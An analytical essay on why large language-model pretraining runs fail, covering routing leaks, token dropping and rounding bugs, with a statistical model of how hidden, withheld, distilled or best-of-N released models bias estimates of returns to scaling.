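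*Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* is one of the few public lists of such bugs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published it in May 2026 after talking to an unnamed person about why runs fail. It links three faults to Llama 4, Gemini 2 Pro and GPT-4, but these links are second-hand, and Patel marks them with "rumor is" or "apparently". The faults themselves are well understood, and researchers have tested two of them in public experiments.

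### Routing that lets later tokens affect earlier ones

In a mixture of experts, the router gives each token a score for every expert. Under the usual method, token choice, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. Many tokens may then go to the same few experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that popular experts overflow while unpopular ones may go untrained for a long time.

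Expert choice, which Google introduced in 2022, avoids this problem by giving each expert a fixed number of tokens, namely those that score highest for it. If a group of T tokens uses K of the E experts per token on average, each expert takes:

N = K × T / E

Every expert now does the same amount of work. But whether an expert takes a given token depends on the other tokens in the group, including later ones.

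For example, suppose an expert has room for two tokens from "the cat sat down", which score 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. It takes "cat" and "sat". If the last word were "still", with a score of 0.7, the expert would take "cat" and "still" instead. Whether the expert takes "sat" therefore gives the model a hint about the next word, which it is supposed to predict. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains that the model learns to rely on such hints in training but doesn't have them in use, when later tokens don't exist yet.

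Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, calculated how much information the hints could carry. With R = K/E, one layer has room for more than this many bits per token:

K × log₂((1 − R) / R)

With 16 experts and two per token, that is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits in a model with nine such layers. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

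Wang and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model to test whether it would learn to use this information. When experts chose from groups of 512 tokens, the loss was about 10% lower than it should have been. Shuffling the tokens before grouping them removed this drop, which suggests that the model had been using information about nearby later words. Groups of 2,048 or 8,192 tokens did not produce the same drop.

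Wang and colleagues call the leak "fatal", but they were proposing a rival method, and later results suggest that the damage depends on the size of the group. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 575-million-parameter models with expert choice and then tested them without access to later tokens. The loss was 0.036 higher in testing than in training with groups of about 2,000 tokens, but only 0.003 higher with groups of about 512,000. The model trained with the larger groups also did better than those trained with token choice. In such a large group, a single token has almost no influence on which other tokens an expert takes.

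Dwarkesh Patel's notes report a rumour that Llama 4 was underwhelming because of expert choice. The rumour may not be independent, because SemiAnalysis had published a more detailed version ten months earlier in *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025). *Meta Superintelligence* says that Meta began training Behemoth with expert choice and switched to token choice partway through. It says that such switches are common, but that this one left Behemoth meaningfully worse than a model trained with token choice throughout.

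If this is right, the switch may have done more harm than the leak. The SemiAnalysis article gives a typical example in which experts choose from about 128,000 tokens at a time. Sun and colleagues' results suggest the leak would have been tiny for groups that large, although their biggest model had only about a thousandth of Behemoth's parameters. Meta says Maverick, one of the two Llama 4 models it released, sends each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others. That sounds like token choice, but it doesn't show how Meta trained Behemoth.

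SemiAnalysis blamed several other decisions. Behemoth processed text in fixed blocks, and in most layers the start of a block had no access to earlier text, which would make long chains of reasoning harder. Meta also switched to data from its own web crawler during the run and had trouble cleaning it. It reportedly added some design changes without testing each separately. With so many changes at once, outsiders can't say how much each mattered. But all of them are faults in the recipe that a competitor could avoid at the same scale.

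### Dropping tokens when an expert is full

Developers who use token choice have to handle overloaded experts another way. In *CIPHER-MoE*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a DeepSeek model on specialised data and found that 10% of the experts received over 88% of the work. A larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, ran out of memory before finishing one training step. A common remedy for overloading is to limit how many tokens an expert accepts and drop the rest. A dropped token skips that expert but continues through the rest of the network.

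When an expert drops tokens, it can leak information about later tokens, depending on which ones it drops. Suppose an expert has room for 100 tokens and 101 arrive from the same text. Dropping the last one doesn't affect the earlier tokens. But if the expert drops the token with the lowest score, a high-scoring token near the end can push out one near the beginning, which gives the model the same kind of hint as expert choice does.

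Dwarkesh Patel writes in his notes that this was apparently an issue with Gemini 2 Pro, but he doesn't say how much harm it did or whether Google fixed it. Google released a Gemini 2.0 Pro, so the fault, if it occurred, did not stop the model from coming out.

Li, Meng and their colleagues deliberately dropped the lowest-scoring tokens while post-training models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Training became 1.10 to 1.94 times faster, and they report no loss of quality. This suggests that dropping tokens is not enough to ruin a large model, though it may be less safe throughout pretraining, since these models already worked before post-training began.

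### Rounding errors in large sums

A large run uses thousands of chips, and each chip works out how the parameters should change based on its own share of the data. The chips then add up their results, which are called gradients. To save time, they can do this in a 16-bit number format called FP16, which keeps only 11 significant binary digits. The gaps between the numbers it can represent therefore widen as the numbers grow:

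| Range | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | about 0.001 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2 |
| 8,192 to 16,384 | 8 |

Suppose a chip starts at zero and adds 1 ten thousand times in FP16. Every total up to 2,048 is exact. The next should be 2,049, but FP16 has no number between 2,048 and 2,050. Since 2,049 is exactly halfway between them, the standard rounding rule picks the one whose last stored binary digit is zero, which is 2,048. The same thing happens at every later step, so the final total is 2,048, about a fifth of the correct answer.

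Dwarkesh Patel's notes use the same example but wrongly put the stall at 1,024, which would make the result about ten times too small. FP16 can represent 1,025 exactly, so the sum would not stall there. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in AI training, the sum would stall earlier, at 256.

These rounding errors accumulate because they all go in the same direction, whereas random ones tend to cancel out. In a real run, small gradients can be lost when a chip adds them to a large running total. Developers can prevent this by keeping the total in a 32-bit format, where counting by ones is exact up to about 16.8 million. It also helps to add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. In the example, this method gives exactly 10,000 even in FP16.

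According to the notes, a bug of this kind slowed GPT-4's training at first. GPT-4 became the best model of its time, so if the story is true, OpenAI found the bug and mainly lost time.

OpenAI staff described a similar problem with GPT-4.5 in a video made after its launch. They said that a rare fault in how PyTorch, a widely used software library, added up numbers had caused several seemingly unrelated symptoms. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an AI-generated summary with quotations, says that the engineers had voted on the likely cause and that the real one got the fewest votes. One fix removed all the symptoms.

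### OpenAI's pretraining troubles in 2025

In the video, OpenAI's staff said they were very unlikely ever to launch a run without bugs. They fixed many of GPT-4.5's problems while it was training. According to extracts in Glenn Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, the expected time to completion was at one point two years, but fell as they resolved the problems. Things that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time.

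The staff also said that some parts of the design scaled in unexpected ways, but that the model's loss on unseen data remained predictable. If so, GPT-4.5 had serious engineering problems but still followed the scaling law. However, they were discussing their own product, and the video is weaker evidence than a published loss curve.

Measurements can also be faulty. OpenAI tests its models on its private code because a model can't have memorised text it has never seen. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that OpenAI discovered during the GPT-4.5 run that parts of this code had been copied from public sources, so some of the apparent progress was memorisation. In the video, the staff called the private code their best test and said they knew it was not public. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had removed the copied parts by then. An error like this makes early experiments look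 too good, so a later run can seem to fall short only because the forecast was too high.

In October 2025, Altman told employees about a new model codenamed Shallotpeat. According to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, a person familiar with the matter said the model was meant to fix bugs in OpenAI's pretraining. The Decoder also reported that during GPT-5's development, some optimisations stopped working as the model grew. This may be the same case as Orion, because The Information had earlier described the same problem with Orion, which was reportedly the planned GPT-5.

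An optimisation can stop working at larger scales while adding compute still helps as much as before. Suppose a new technique makes small models 1.5 times as efficient but does nothing for large ones. A forecast based on the small models will overestimate the performance of large ones, but ten times the compute will still help as much as it did with the old methods.

By late November, OpenAI was developing another model, codenamed Garlic, which used the bug fixes from Shallotpeat. According to The Information's account, relayed in *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google* (Sun, 2025), Mark Chen told colleagues that OpenAI had solved key pretraining problems and could now give a small model the knowledge that had previously required a much larger one. The company had already started on an even bigger model using the lessons from Garlic.

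If bug fixes caused most of this improvement, GPT-4.5's scores understate what its compute could have achieved. But better data or distillation can also make a small model more knowledgeable, and the report doesn't separate these causes. Chen was also speaking to staff soon after Google's Gemini 3 took the lead on most benchmarks, so he had reason to sound confident. The decision to train a bigger model is better evidence of what OpenAI believed, because a company that thought scaling was no longer worthwhile would be unlikely to use its chips that way.

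### How a claim about OpenAI lost its condition

On November 28, 2025, *TPUv7*, another SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), claimed that since GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run that was "broadly deployed for a new frontier model". The claim spread widely, but headlines dropped the condition about deployment and reported that OpenAI had not completed any successful full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o.

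The short version is false unless GPT-4.5 counts as unsuccessful. OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 and released it in February 2025. In the system card, OpenAI called the model its largest yet and said it scaled pretraining further than GPT-4o.

The original sentence could still be true. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview at very high prices, so it arguably never deployed the model broadly. GPT-5 was released broadly, but it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI argues.

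Whether a company deploys a model broadly depends on its price and the available chips as well as on how well training went. SemiAnalysis encouraged the misreading, though, by presenting OpenAI's record as a sign of a "significant technical hurdle". It made this claim in passing, without a source, in an article about Google's TPU chips, to argue that Google had overcome this hurdle by training Gemini 3 on them. The article treats large-scale pretraining as difficult but still worth doing, so it is a poor source for the idea that pretraining is no longer worthwhile.

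### How often runs go wrong

Some researchers publish all their runs, including the bad ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and how the data is shuffled.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers with sudden jumps in loss and poor final scores. Both were among the ten largest models, so the outlier rate was 4% overall and 20% at the largest size. With only ten runs at that size, the true rate there could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If size had no effect, the chance of both outliers being in the largest group would be about 4%, so this is modest evidence that instability increases with size.

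A low return to scale can't explain these two failures, because eight other models of the same size did well with the same compute. A company that had trained only one model of that size, with an unlucky seed, might have concluded that the larger size didn't help.

The outliers' parameters began to behave unusually long before their scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could reliably predict a run's final performance only after at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps, so using their method to stop bad runs early would have saved little compute. Engineers at an AI company would watch a large run more closely, and could return to an earlier saved version and change the settings.

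Public records of much larger runs contain many failures that the teams overcame. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lists four:

| Model | Chips and duration | Recorded problems |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | about 1,000 A100s, 2 months | 35 manual restarts; over 100 machines cycled |
| BLOOM-176B | 384 A100s, 3.5 months | frequent jumps in loss |
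| GLM-130B | 768 A100s, 2 months | worsening jumps in loss; some numerical breakdowns |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,000 H100s, 54 days | 419 failures, 99% recovered automatically |

The first three date from 2022, when engineers did much of the recovery by hand. Two years later, Llama 3's training had a failure about every three hours, and software handled nearly all of them. All four models were finished and released, which is partly why their records are so well known. Those records show that a run can be completed despite hundreds of faults, but not how many large runs fail completely.

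Foreman's record of Argonne's own project, AuroraGPT, is more useful for current practice because it includes unfinished and failed runs. In August 2026 it listed two completed models with 2 billion parameters, two with 20 billion that were still training, and one with 80 billion that had failed within its first 14 steps.

The 80-billion-parameter model broke down numerically with three different optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters. Foreman blames the limits of bfloat16 arithmetic at the model's greater width. The remedy was to raise the learning rate more gradually at the start and to limit the size of the updates. One of the failed attempts ran for 12 hours on 512 machines, or about 6,100 node-hours. The smaller models had not had this problem. The failure does not show how good an 80-billion-parameter model would be once trained.

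None of these records gives a failure rate for full-scale runs at companies such as OpenAI. The largest PolyPythias models have about a thousandth of the parameters of the largest Llama 3 model, and five runs at one laboratory is a very small sample. But technical failures are common enough that a disappointing run is weak evidence about scaling until the cause of its poor result is known.

### Whether new bugs lower the return anyway

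If each increase in size brings new bugs, companies will keep losing runs, and the average attempt will achieve less than the scaling law implies, even if the law is correct. That would be a reason to doubt that scaling is worthwhile. In his notes, Dwarkesh Patel asks whether runs fail in only a handful of ways that a company could fix permanently. The person he talked to expected new problems to keep appearing at each scale, and thought numerical precision alone could go wrong in many ways. AuroraGPT's trouble at 80 billion parameters fits this view.

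The objection is right about the average attempt, but the effect may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose 30% of runs at a new, tenfold larger scale fail completely, and the company starts again each time until one succeeds. On average it pays for 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 runs, so it spends 14.3 times as much compute as on its previous model instead of ten times. If the successful run raises the log-odds of a test score by 0.79, the gain per tenfold increase in spending is:

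0.79 ÷ log₁₀(14.3) ≈ 0.68

This is about 14% less than without failures. If the company notices each failure a tenth of the way through, the gain is about 0.78, almost the full amount. The risk matters more for a company that can afford only one attempt, because its expected gain falls to 0.7 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55.

The calculation also assumes that the smaller runs never failed. If 30% of them failed too, a success would cost 1.43 times as much at both scales, and the gain from a tenfold increase in spending would still be 0.79. Bugs reduce the return to scale only if, as runs grow, failures become more frequent or take up a larger share of the budget. The PolyPythias outliers are weak evidence that failures might become more frequent, but those models are tiny.

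Companies also learn from failures. Garlic reportedly benefited from fixes OpenAI developed for Shallotpeat, and OpenAI's staff said in the video that retraining a model like GPT-4 had become much more manageable. That helps less at the frontier, where each run is larger than any before it. GPT-4.5 took the work of hundreds of people, which FLOP counts don't include.

The public cases don't look like a lasting obstacle to scaling. Behemoth disappointed Meta at a scale that OpenAI had already exceeded with GPT-4.5, and AuroraGPT's 80-billion-parameter model failed at a size that other developers had passed years earlier. The sceptic's case would be much stronger if a problem went unfixed for years. If several skilled teams could not train a stable model above a certain size, it would hardly matter in practice whether we called the obstacle a bug or a limit to scaling.

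## Which way the missing runs bias estimates of scaling returns

Hidden failures make the return to scale look too high only if companies release a smaller share of their large runs than of their small ones. If they release the same share at every scale, outsiders overestimate how good a typical run is but get the return to scale right. If they release a larger share of their large runs, the return looks too low. Most of the other mechanisms, such as withholding the strongest models, also tend to make it look too low.

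### A simple model of release decisions

Suppose a model's score on some test depends on its training compute and on everything else:

score = a + b·x + e

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and b is the return to scale, meaning the points gained from ten times the compute. The last term, e, covers everything else that makes one run better than another, including the recipe, the data, bugs and luck. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about two thirds of runs score within σ points of the line.

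Real models fit this pattern fairly well on broad measures of capability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined eight benchmarks into a few measures for 77 public models from 21 families. Within each family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. But the steepest family they plotted gained more than four times as much from ten times the compute as the flattest, so using a single b for all developers is a simplification. Because the sample included only public models, it may also be missing families that scaled badly.

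Scores on individual tests rise less regularly with scale than broad indices do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or fell. Averaging many tests hides much of this irregularity, so a broad index can follow a straight line even when many of the individual benchmarks don't.

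The model also needs a rule for which runs the public sees. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of how design choices affect performance, points out that people tend to release a model when it does well, and that nobody can study variants that developers never trained or reported. The simplest such rule is a release bar, which may depend on compute:

bar = c₀ + c₁·x

A company releases a model if the model's score reaches a minimum, called the bar. The bar's slope, c₁, is the number of points the bar rises when compute grows tenfold. If the bar is fixed, c₁ is zero.

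The share of runs that clear the bar depends on how far it lies above or below the average run, measured in standard deviations:

α = (c₀ + c₁·x − a − b·x) / σ

When α is 0, the bar equals the average score and half the runs clear it. *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter in Greene's econometrics textbook, gives the average of a normal distribution after removing everything below a cut-off. Applied to training runs, the formula is:

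average released score = a + b·x + σ·λ(α), where λ(α) = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α))

φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α, and Φ(α) is the share of the curve below α, so 1 − Φ(α) is the share of runs released. The term σ·λ(α) is the average amount by which released runs beat a typical run at their scale. It is almost zero if nearly every run clears the bar, and it grows as the bar gets harder to clear.

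The apparent return is the rate at which this average rises with x. The first part, a + b·x, rises by b. The second part changes because α rises by (c₁ − b)/σ for each unit of x, while λ rises by δ = λ·(λ − α) for each unit of α. Multiplying these by σ gives δ·(c₁ − b), so:

apparent return = b + δ·(c₁ − b) = (1 − δ)·b + δ·c₁

Since δ lies between 0 and 1, the apparent return is a weighted average of the true return and the bar's slope, with weight δ on the bar's slope. If companies release nearly everything, δ is close to 0 and outsiders see something close to the true return. δ is 0.64 when half the runs clear the bar, and it approaches 1 when companies release almost nothing. The apparent return then mostly reflects the bar's slope, because the few released models score only slightly above the bar.

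The apparent return is therefore too high only if c₁ is greater than b, that is, if the bar rises faster with compute than capability does. Greene's chapter derives the fixed-bar case, where the apparent slope is (1 − δ)·b and always too low. It adds that ordinary regressions on samples cut off this way usually give estimates too close to zero.

### Three release bars compared

Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to the average score (b = 10), and scores at each scale have a standard deviation of 5 points. At the smaller scale, the average run scores 50, and the bar for making a run public is also 50. Half the runs clear it, and they average 54.0. At the larger scale, the average run scores 60, and the average that outsiders see depends on the bar at that scale.

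| Bar at the larger scale | Share of larger runs released | Their average score | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (fixed) | 98% | 60.3 | 6.3 |
| 60 (rises by 10) | 50% | 64.0 | 10.0 |
| 65 (rises by 15) | 16% | 67.6 | 13.6 |

If the bar for release is fixed, a larger run misses it only by scoring at least two standard deviations below the average for its size. The company therefore releases nearly all of its larger runs but only the better half of its smaller ones. Outsiders end up comparing good small models with typical large ones and see a gain of 6.3 points instead of 10, so the missing runs make scaling look less effective than it is.

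If the release bar rises by 10 points, the same amount as capability, released models beat the average run by 4 points at both scales. That excess cancels when the scales are compared, so the estimated return is correct.

That excess still matters to someone planning the next run. Suppose a company's last model scored 54 partly through luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. A run with ten times the compute will score 60 on average, a gain of 6 points, and will miss the new bar of 60 half the time. The staff could be disappointed even though the return to scale hasn't changed.

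If the bar rises by 15 points, only about one larger run in six clears it. Those runs average 7.6 points above a typical larger run, so the apparent return is 13.6 points. This is the case people have in mind when they say that hidden failures make scaling look better than it is.

In all three cases, the size of the bias depends on σ and on how the share of released runs changes. Released runs beat the average by about 0.06σ if 98% are released, 0.2σ if 90% are, 0.8σ if half are and 1.5σ if 16% are. The earlier example of ten companies, in which three larger runs failed and the public saw a gain of 10 points instead of 7, assumed that every smaller run had succeeded, so the share released fell from 100% to 70%. If three in ten of the smaller runs had failed in the same way, hiding the failures would not have changed the apparent return. The argument about hidden failures works only if companies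 hide a larger share of runs as compute grows, and people who make it usually don't state that assumption.

The example also assumes a high bar. If the bar started at 40 and rose to 55, the share of runs released would fall only from 98% to 84%, and the apparent return would be 11.2. A bar that rises too fast biases the estimate only slightly as long as most runs still clear it.

A standard deviation (σ) of half a tenfold gain is roughly in line with the data. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency, or 1.6 tenfold increases, between the 90th and 10th percentiles within companies. Those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so σ is about 0.63 of a tenfold gain. With σ at 6.3 points instead of 5, the three apparent returns are 5.7, 10.0 and 13.6. However, using only released models biases the estimate of σ down, because leaving out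 weak runs narrows the visible spread. If the weakest half of runs is missing, the visible spread is only 60% of the true one. Specialised models and errors in the compute figures push the estimate up, because they add variation that has little to do with how well a run went.

The sharp bar is the least realistic part of the model. Companies consider prices, customer demand and many tests, and OpenAI's executives reportedly planned to judge Orion largely by gut feeling. Suppose companies decide on releases by an overall impression that has a correlation of only 0.5 with the score on the test outsiders use. If the shares released stay the same, each bias is half as large, and the apparent returns become 8.1, 10.0 and 11.8.

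### Which bar is realistic

Larger models cost more to run, so they have to be more capable to attract customers. Under Chinchilla's rule, a company that trains with ten times the compute makes the model √10 ≈ 3.2 times larger, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much arithmetic to generate. Customers who don't need the extra capability will prefer the cheaper model. Customers can also spend the same money on letting a smaller model reason for longer, so the larger model has to outperform the smaller one even when it gets that extra time.

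Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, wrote that a model about 50 times the size of GPT-4 could probably run on the hardware of the time for around $3,000 per million output tokens. It would be viable only if it created enormous value for customers, and Erdil guessed that smaller models that reasoned at length would do better at most customers' budgets. The cost of running large models had already affected real products. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and gave rapid growth in demand as one reason for the smaller size.

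Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching a given level of capability drops rapidly, partly because smaller models catch up with earlier large ones through distillation. Falling prices help a shelved model less than they seem to, because by the time the company could afford to offer it, a smaller model may do the same work.

Within model families, the missing member tends to be the largest. Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick but not Behemoth, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet but not Opus. The regression by Mertens and colleagues adjusts for developer and release period, which removes most of the bias from a release standard that rises over time for all models. But if a company holds its large models to a higher standard than the small ones it sells at the same time, the estimated return to scale will still be too high.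 However, the known cases may overrepresent large models, because people notice when a promised flagship fails to appear but not when a company drops a small model it never announced.

Companies also have reasons to release a large model even if it disappoints. They can't recover the money spent on training, so a release makes sense if the revenue and publicity are worth more than the chips needed to run the model. Shelving a run that cost half a billion dollars also leaves a company with no new model to show investors while its competitors keep launching products.

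GPT-4.5 is the best example. Altman warned at the launch that it "won't crush benchmarks", as Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI told developers that it was not a replacement for GPT-4o. Less than seven weeks later, the company announced that it would withdraw the model from developers. *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, names the newer GPT-4.1 as the recommended replacement. GPT-4.5 was therefore good enough to launch but not to keep on sale to developers. Launching it was enough to produce public evidence on scaling, since outsiders need only a few weeks to test a model. The modest name probably made it easier to launch, because a model called GPT-5 would have had to meet higher expectations.

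GPT-4.5 probably fell short of OpenAI's usual standard by much less than the data of Mertens and colleagues suggest. They break down the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best-scoring model of their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of their last. Factors specific to the individual models subtract 1.3 from the log-odds of the score, which means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 did by Meta's. But they put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. The middling estimates of its cluster and training time, 185 million chip-hours, suggest something closer to 2 × 10²⁶. At the average return to compute that they estimate, an overestimate of that size would account for about 1.0 of the 1.3.

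Companies' expectations may matter more than costs. If a model only has to beat the company's previous one, and each run uses ten times the compute of the last, about nine in ten runs clear the bar in the example above. The bar then rises with capability, and the estimated return is about right. The estimate becomes too high if returns fall but expectations don't. Suppose ten times the compute used to add 15 points, and the true return then drops to 10. If companies still require 15, the public results show a return of 13.6, as in the last row of the table, because the failures are hidden. Most of the slowdown would be hidden too.

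This is a good reason to take hidden failures seriously, but such a slowdown would be hard to conceal for long. The share of larger runs released would fall from half to a sixth, so outsiders would notice that large models had become rare. Companies would also lower their expectations, because if every developer runs into the same problem, a model only has to beat competitors that are also falling short. OpenAI seems to have made this adjustment when it released GPT-4.5 under a lesser name. Meta, by contrast, dropped Behemoth while its competitors were still improving quickly, which kept raising the standard the model had to meet.

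The shape of the data offers another test of the theory. If the true relationship and the bar are both straight lines, selection makes the apparent curve bend upward. With the fixed bar, the apparent return rises from 3.6 points per tenfold increase at the smaller scale to 8.9 at the larger one. With the bar that rises by 15, it goes from 13.2 to 14.0. Mertens and colleagues found the opposite among major developers: the return was 1.10 for the half of the models with less compute and 0.47 for the other half. A straight bar can't explain that drop. The true return may have declined, companies may have been more lenient with their very largest models, or overestimates of compute like the one for GPT-4.5 may have flattened the upper half. The mechanisms below could also contribute.

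### When the strongest models are missing

A company that withholds its most capable models sets a ceiling, rather than a floor, on the capability of the models it releases. The apparent return is again a weighted average, now of the true return and the ceiling's slope. If the ceiling is a fixed level of danger, its slope is zero, which pulls the apparent return toward zero.

Suppose companies release every model that scores below 65 and withhold the rest, with b and σ as before. The table shows three scales, each with ten times the compute of the one before.

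| Average score of all runs | Share released | Average released score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 50.0 | – |
| 60 | 84% | 58.6 | 8.6 |
| 70 | 16% | 62.4 | 3.8 |

The true gain is 10 points at each step, but the publicly visible gain falls to 8.6 and then 3.8. The returns to scaling seem to shrink only because more of the successes are hidden. Hiding them also bends the apparent curve downward, as in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Hidden successes are unlikely to explain their result, though, because their sample ends in March 2025, before most of the known cases of withheld models.

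In practice, the ceiling on released models can rise as safeguards improve, and then it distorts the evidence only briefly. Anthropic offered customers a model at Mythos Preview's level about two months after withholding the original. The distortion is probably larger now, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both holding back much stronger models. Mills reports that some people see keeping frontier models inside the companies as a solution, with outside access only through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Outsiders would then see some of what the models could do, but would have no general benchmark score or compute figure to plot.

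A company can withhold both its weakest models, because it finds them disappointing, and its strongest, because it considers them dangerous. The public then sees only the middle of the range. The two omissions partly cancel out in the average score, but they may not in the estimated return to scale, because each may be common at a different scale.

### Distilled models at their own compute

A distilled model scores better than you would expect from its own training compute. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), distillation often needed less compute than ordinary training to reach the same loss if the teacher's training wasn't counted, but more if it was.

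Companies mostly distil large models into smaller ones, which raises the smaller models' scores and makes the return to scaling look too low. In the running example, if distillation raised the smaller model's score by 4 points, the apparent return would fall from 10 points to 6.

The bias reverses when the larger model in a comparison is the distilled one. Erdil thought both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably learned from larger models, although Amodei later denied this for Sonnet. If an analyst compares a distilled model with an older, smaller one that had no teacher, the teacher's contribution looks like a benefit of the extra compute.

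Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", the advantage that their regression attributes to the developer instead of to scale. This adjustment works if the developer distils all its models to a similar extent. If it distils only the small ones, the adjustment can't remove the boost that distillation gives them over the large ones, and the estimated return to scale is too low.

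### Release delay

A late release has little effect on a plain chart of scores against compute, because the model's point still appears in the right place, some months after the company finished training. Until then the newest and largest runs are missing, so the chart covers a smaller range of compute than companies have explored.

Release delays can bias estimates that adjust for release date. A model trained in February and released in September is compared with models that benefited from seven more months of research, so it looks inefficient for its compute. If companies hold back their largest models longest, for instance because safety testing takes more time, the estimated return to scale will be slightly too low.

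A release delay changes the speed of the trend in the best public models only if the delay itself is changing. A constant delay of six months shifts the whole trend six months later and leaves its speed the same. If the delay grows from three months to nine over two years, public models cover only 18 months of progress in 24 months, so the public trend is 25% too slow. While the delay is shrinking, the public trend is too fast.

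Delays may have grown. *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, an August 2026 item from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said Anthropic had finished training a model called Metis in February and had still not released it. Patel thought the gap between internal and public models was widening and blamed political pressure. This is one analyst's claim, and the item gives no evidence for it. Patel also said that companies were adding overly aggressive safety filters to please regulators, which would make the public models less useful.

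### Publishing the best of several attempts

A developer can also train or tune several versions of a model and publish only the best. If the versions' scores follow a normal distribution, the best one beats the average by an amount that depends on the number of attempts, N:

| Attempts (N) | Expected excess | In points, if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 7.7 |

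If a developer makes the same number of attempts at each scale, every published score is too high by the same amount and the estimated return to scale is correct. But the largest runs are usually too expensive to repeat, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that easier experimentation at small scales may be one reason why developers of smaller models look more efficient. Suppose a company publishes the best of ten small models and its only large one. Selection raises the small model's score by 7.7 points, so the apparent return falls from 10 points to 2.3.

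That figure is an upper extreme, because a standard deviation of 5 points reflects differences between whole recipes and companies, and versions of one recipe usually differ much less. If their standard deviation were only 1 point, the boost would be 1.5 points and the apparent return would be 8.5 points.

Post-training costs far less than pretraining, so a developer can make many versions of even its largest model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could privately test several versions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before launching Llama 4, and Google tested 10. If companies put more effort into tuning their flagships than their small models, this selection raises the scores of the largest models and makes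 the return to scale look too high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent figures for the simulated gain: about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20 versions. They can't both describe the same simulation, because extra attempts never lower the expected best score.

Its experiments on the real leaderboard suggest a gain nearer the lower figure. Two versions of a model called Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. Two random draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13σ on average, so if that 38-point gap is typical, σ would be about 34 and the best of ten would get a boost of roughly 50 points. But a single pair is very weak evidence, and the scores had margins of error between 18 and 29 points.

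In another experiment, two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was due to chance and would probably disappear if people voted again. If the versions really differ, the best one keeps at least part of its advantage, and the published score may describe it fairly. But that score then reflects the compute spent on every attempt, while a chart shows only the compute spent on the best one.

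Ten runs at the smaller scale cost about as much as one run with ten times the compute. In the running example, the best of the ten would score 7.7 points above an average small run, while the large run would score 10 points above it on average. Scaling up is still the better choice, but repeating the small run and keeping the best result could achieve much of the same gain.

### The direction of each bias

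The table shows how each mechanism affects the answers to the three questions about scaling. The first two columns compare the return estimated from released models with the true return. The last column compares the trend in the best public models with the trend in the best models companies have, released or not.

| Mechanism | Return when training works | Gain from the average attempt | Trend of the best public models |
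|---|---|---|---|
| Weak runs hidden more often at larger scales | Too high, unless bugs caused the extra failures | Too high | Little effect, since weak models rarely set records |
| Weak runs hidden equally often at every scale | About right | Return about right, but the next run's score is overestimated | Little effect |
| Weak runs hidden less often at larger scales | Too low | Too low | Little effect |
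| Strongest models withheld, mostly at larger scales | Too low | Too low | Too slow while the gap is growing |
| Small distilled models plotted at their own compute | Too low | Too low | No direct effect, because the trend ignores compute |
| Large distilled models compared with older undistilled ones | Too high | Too high | No direct effect |
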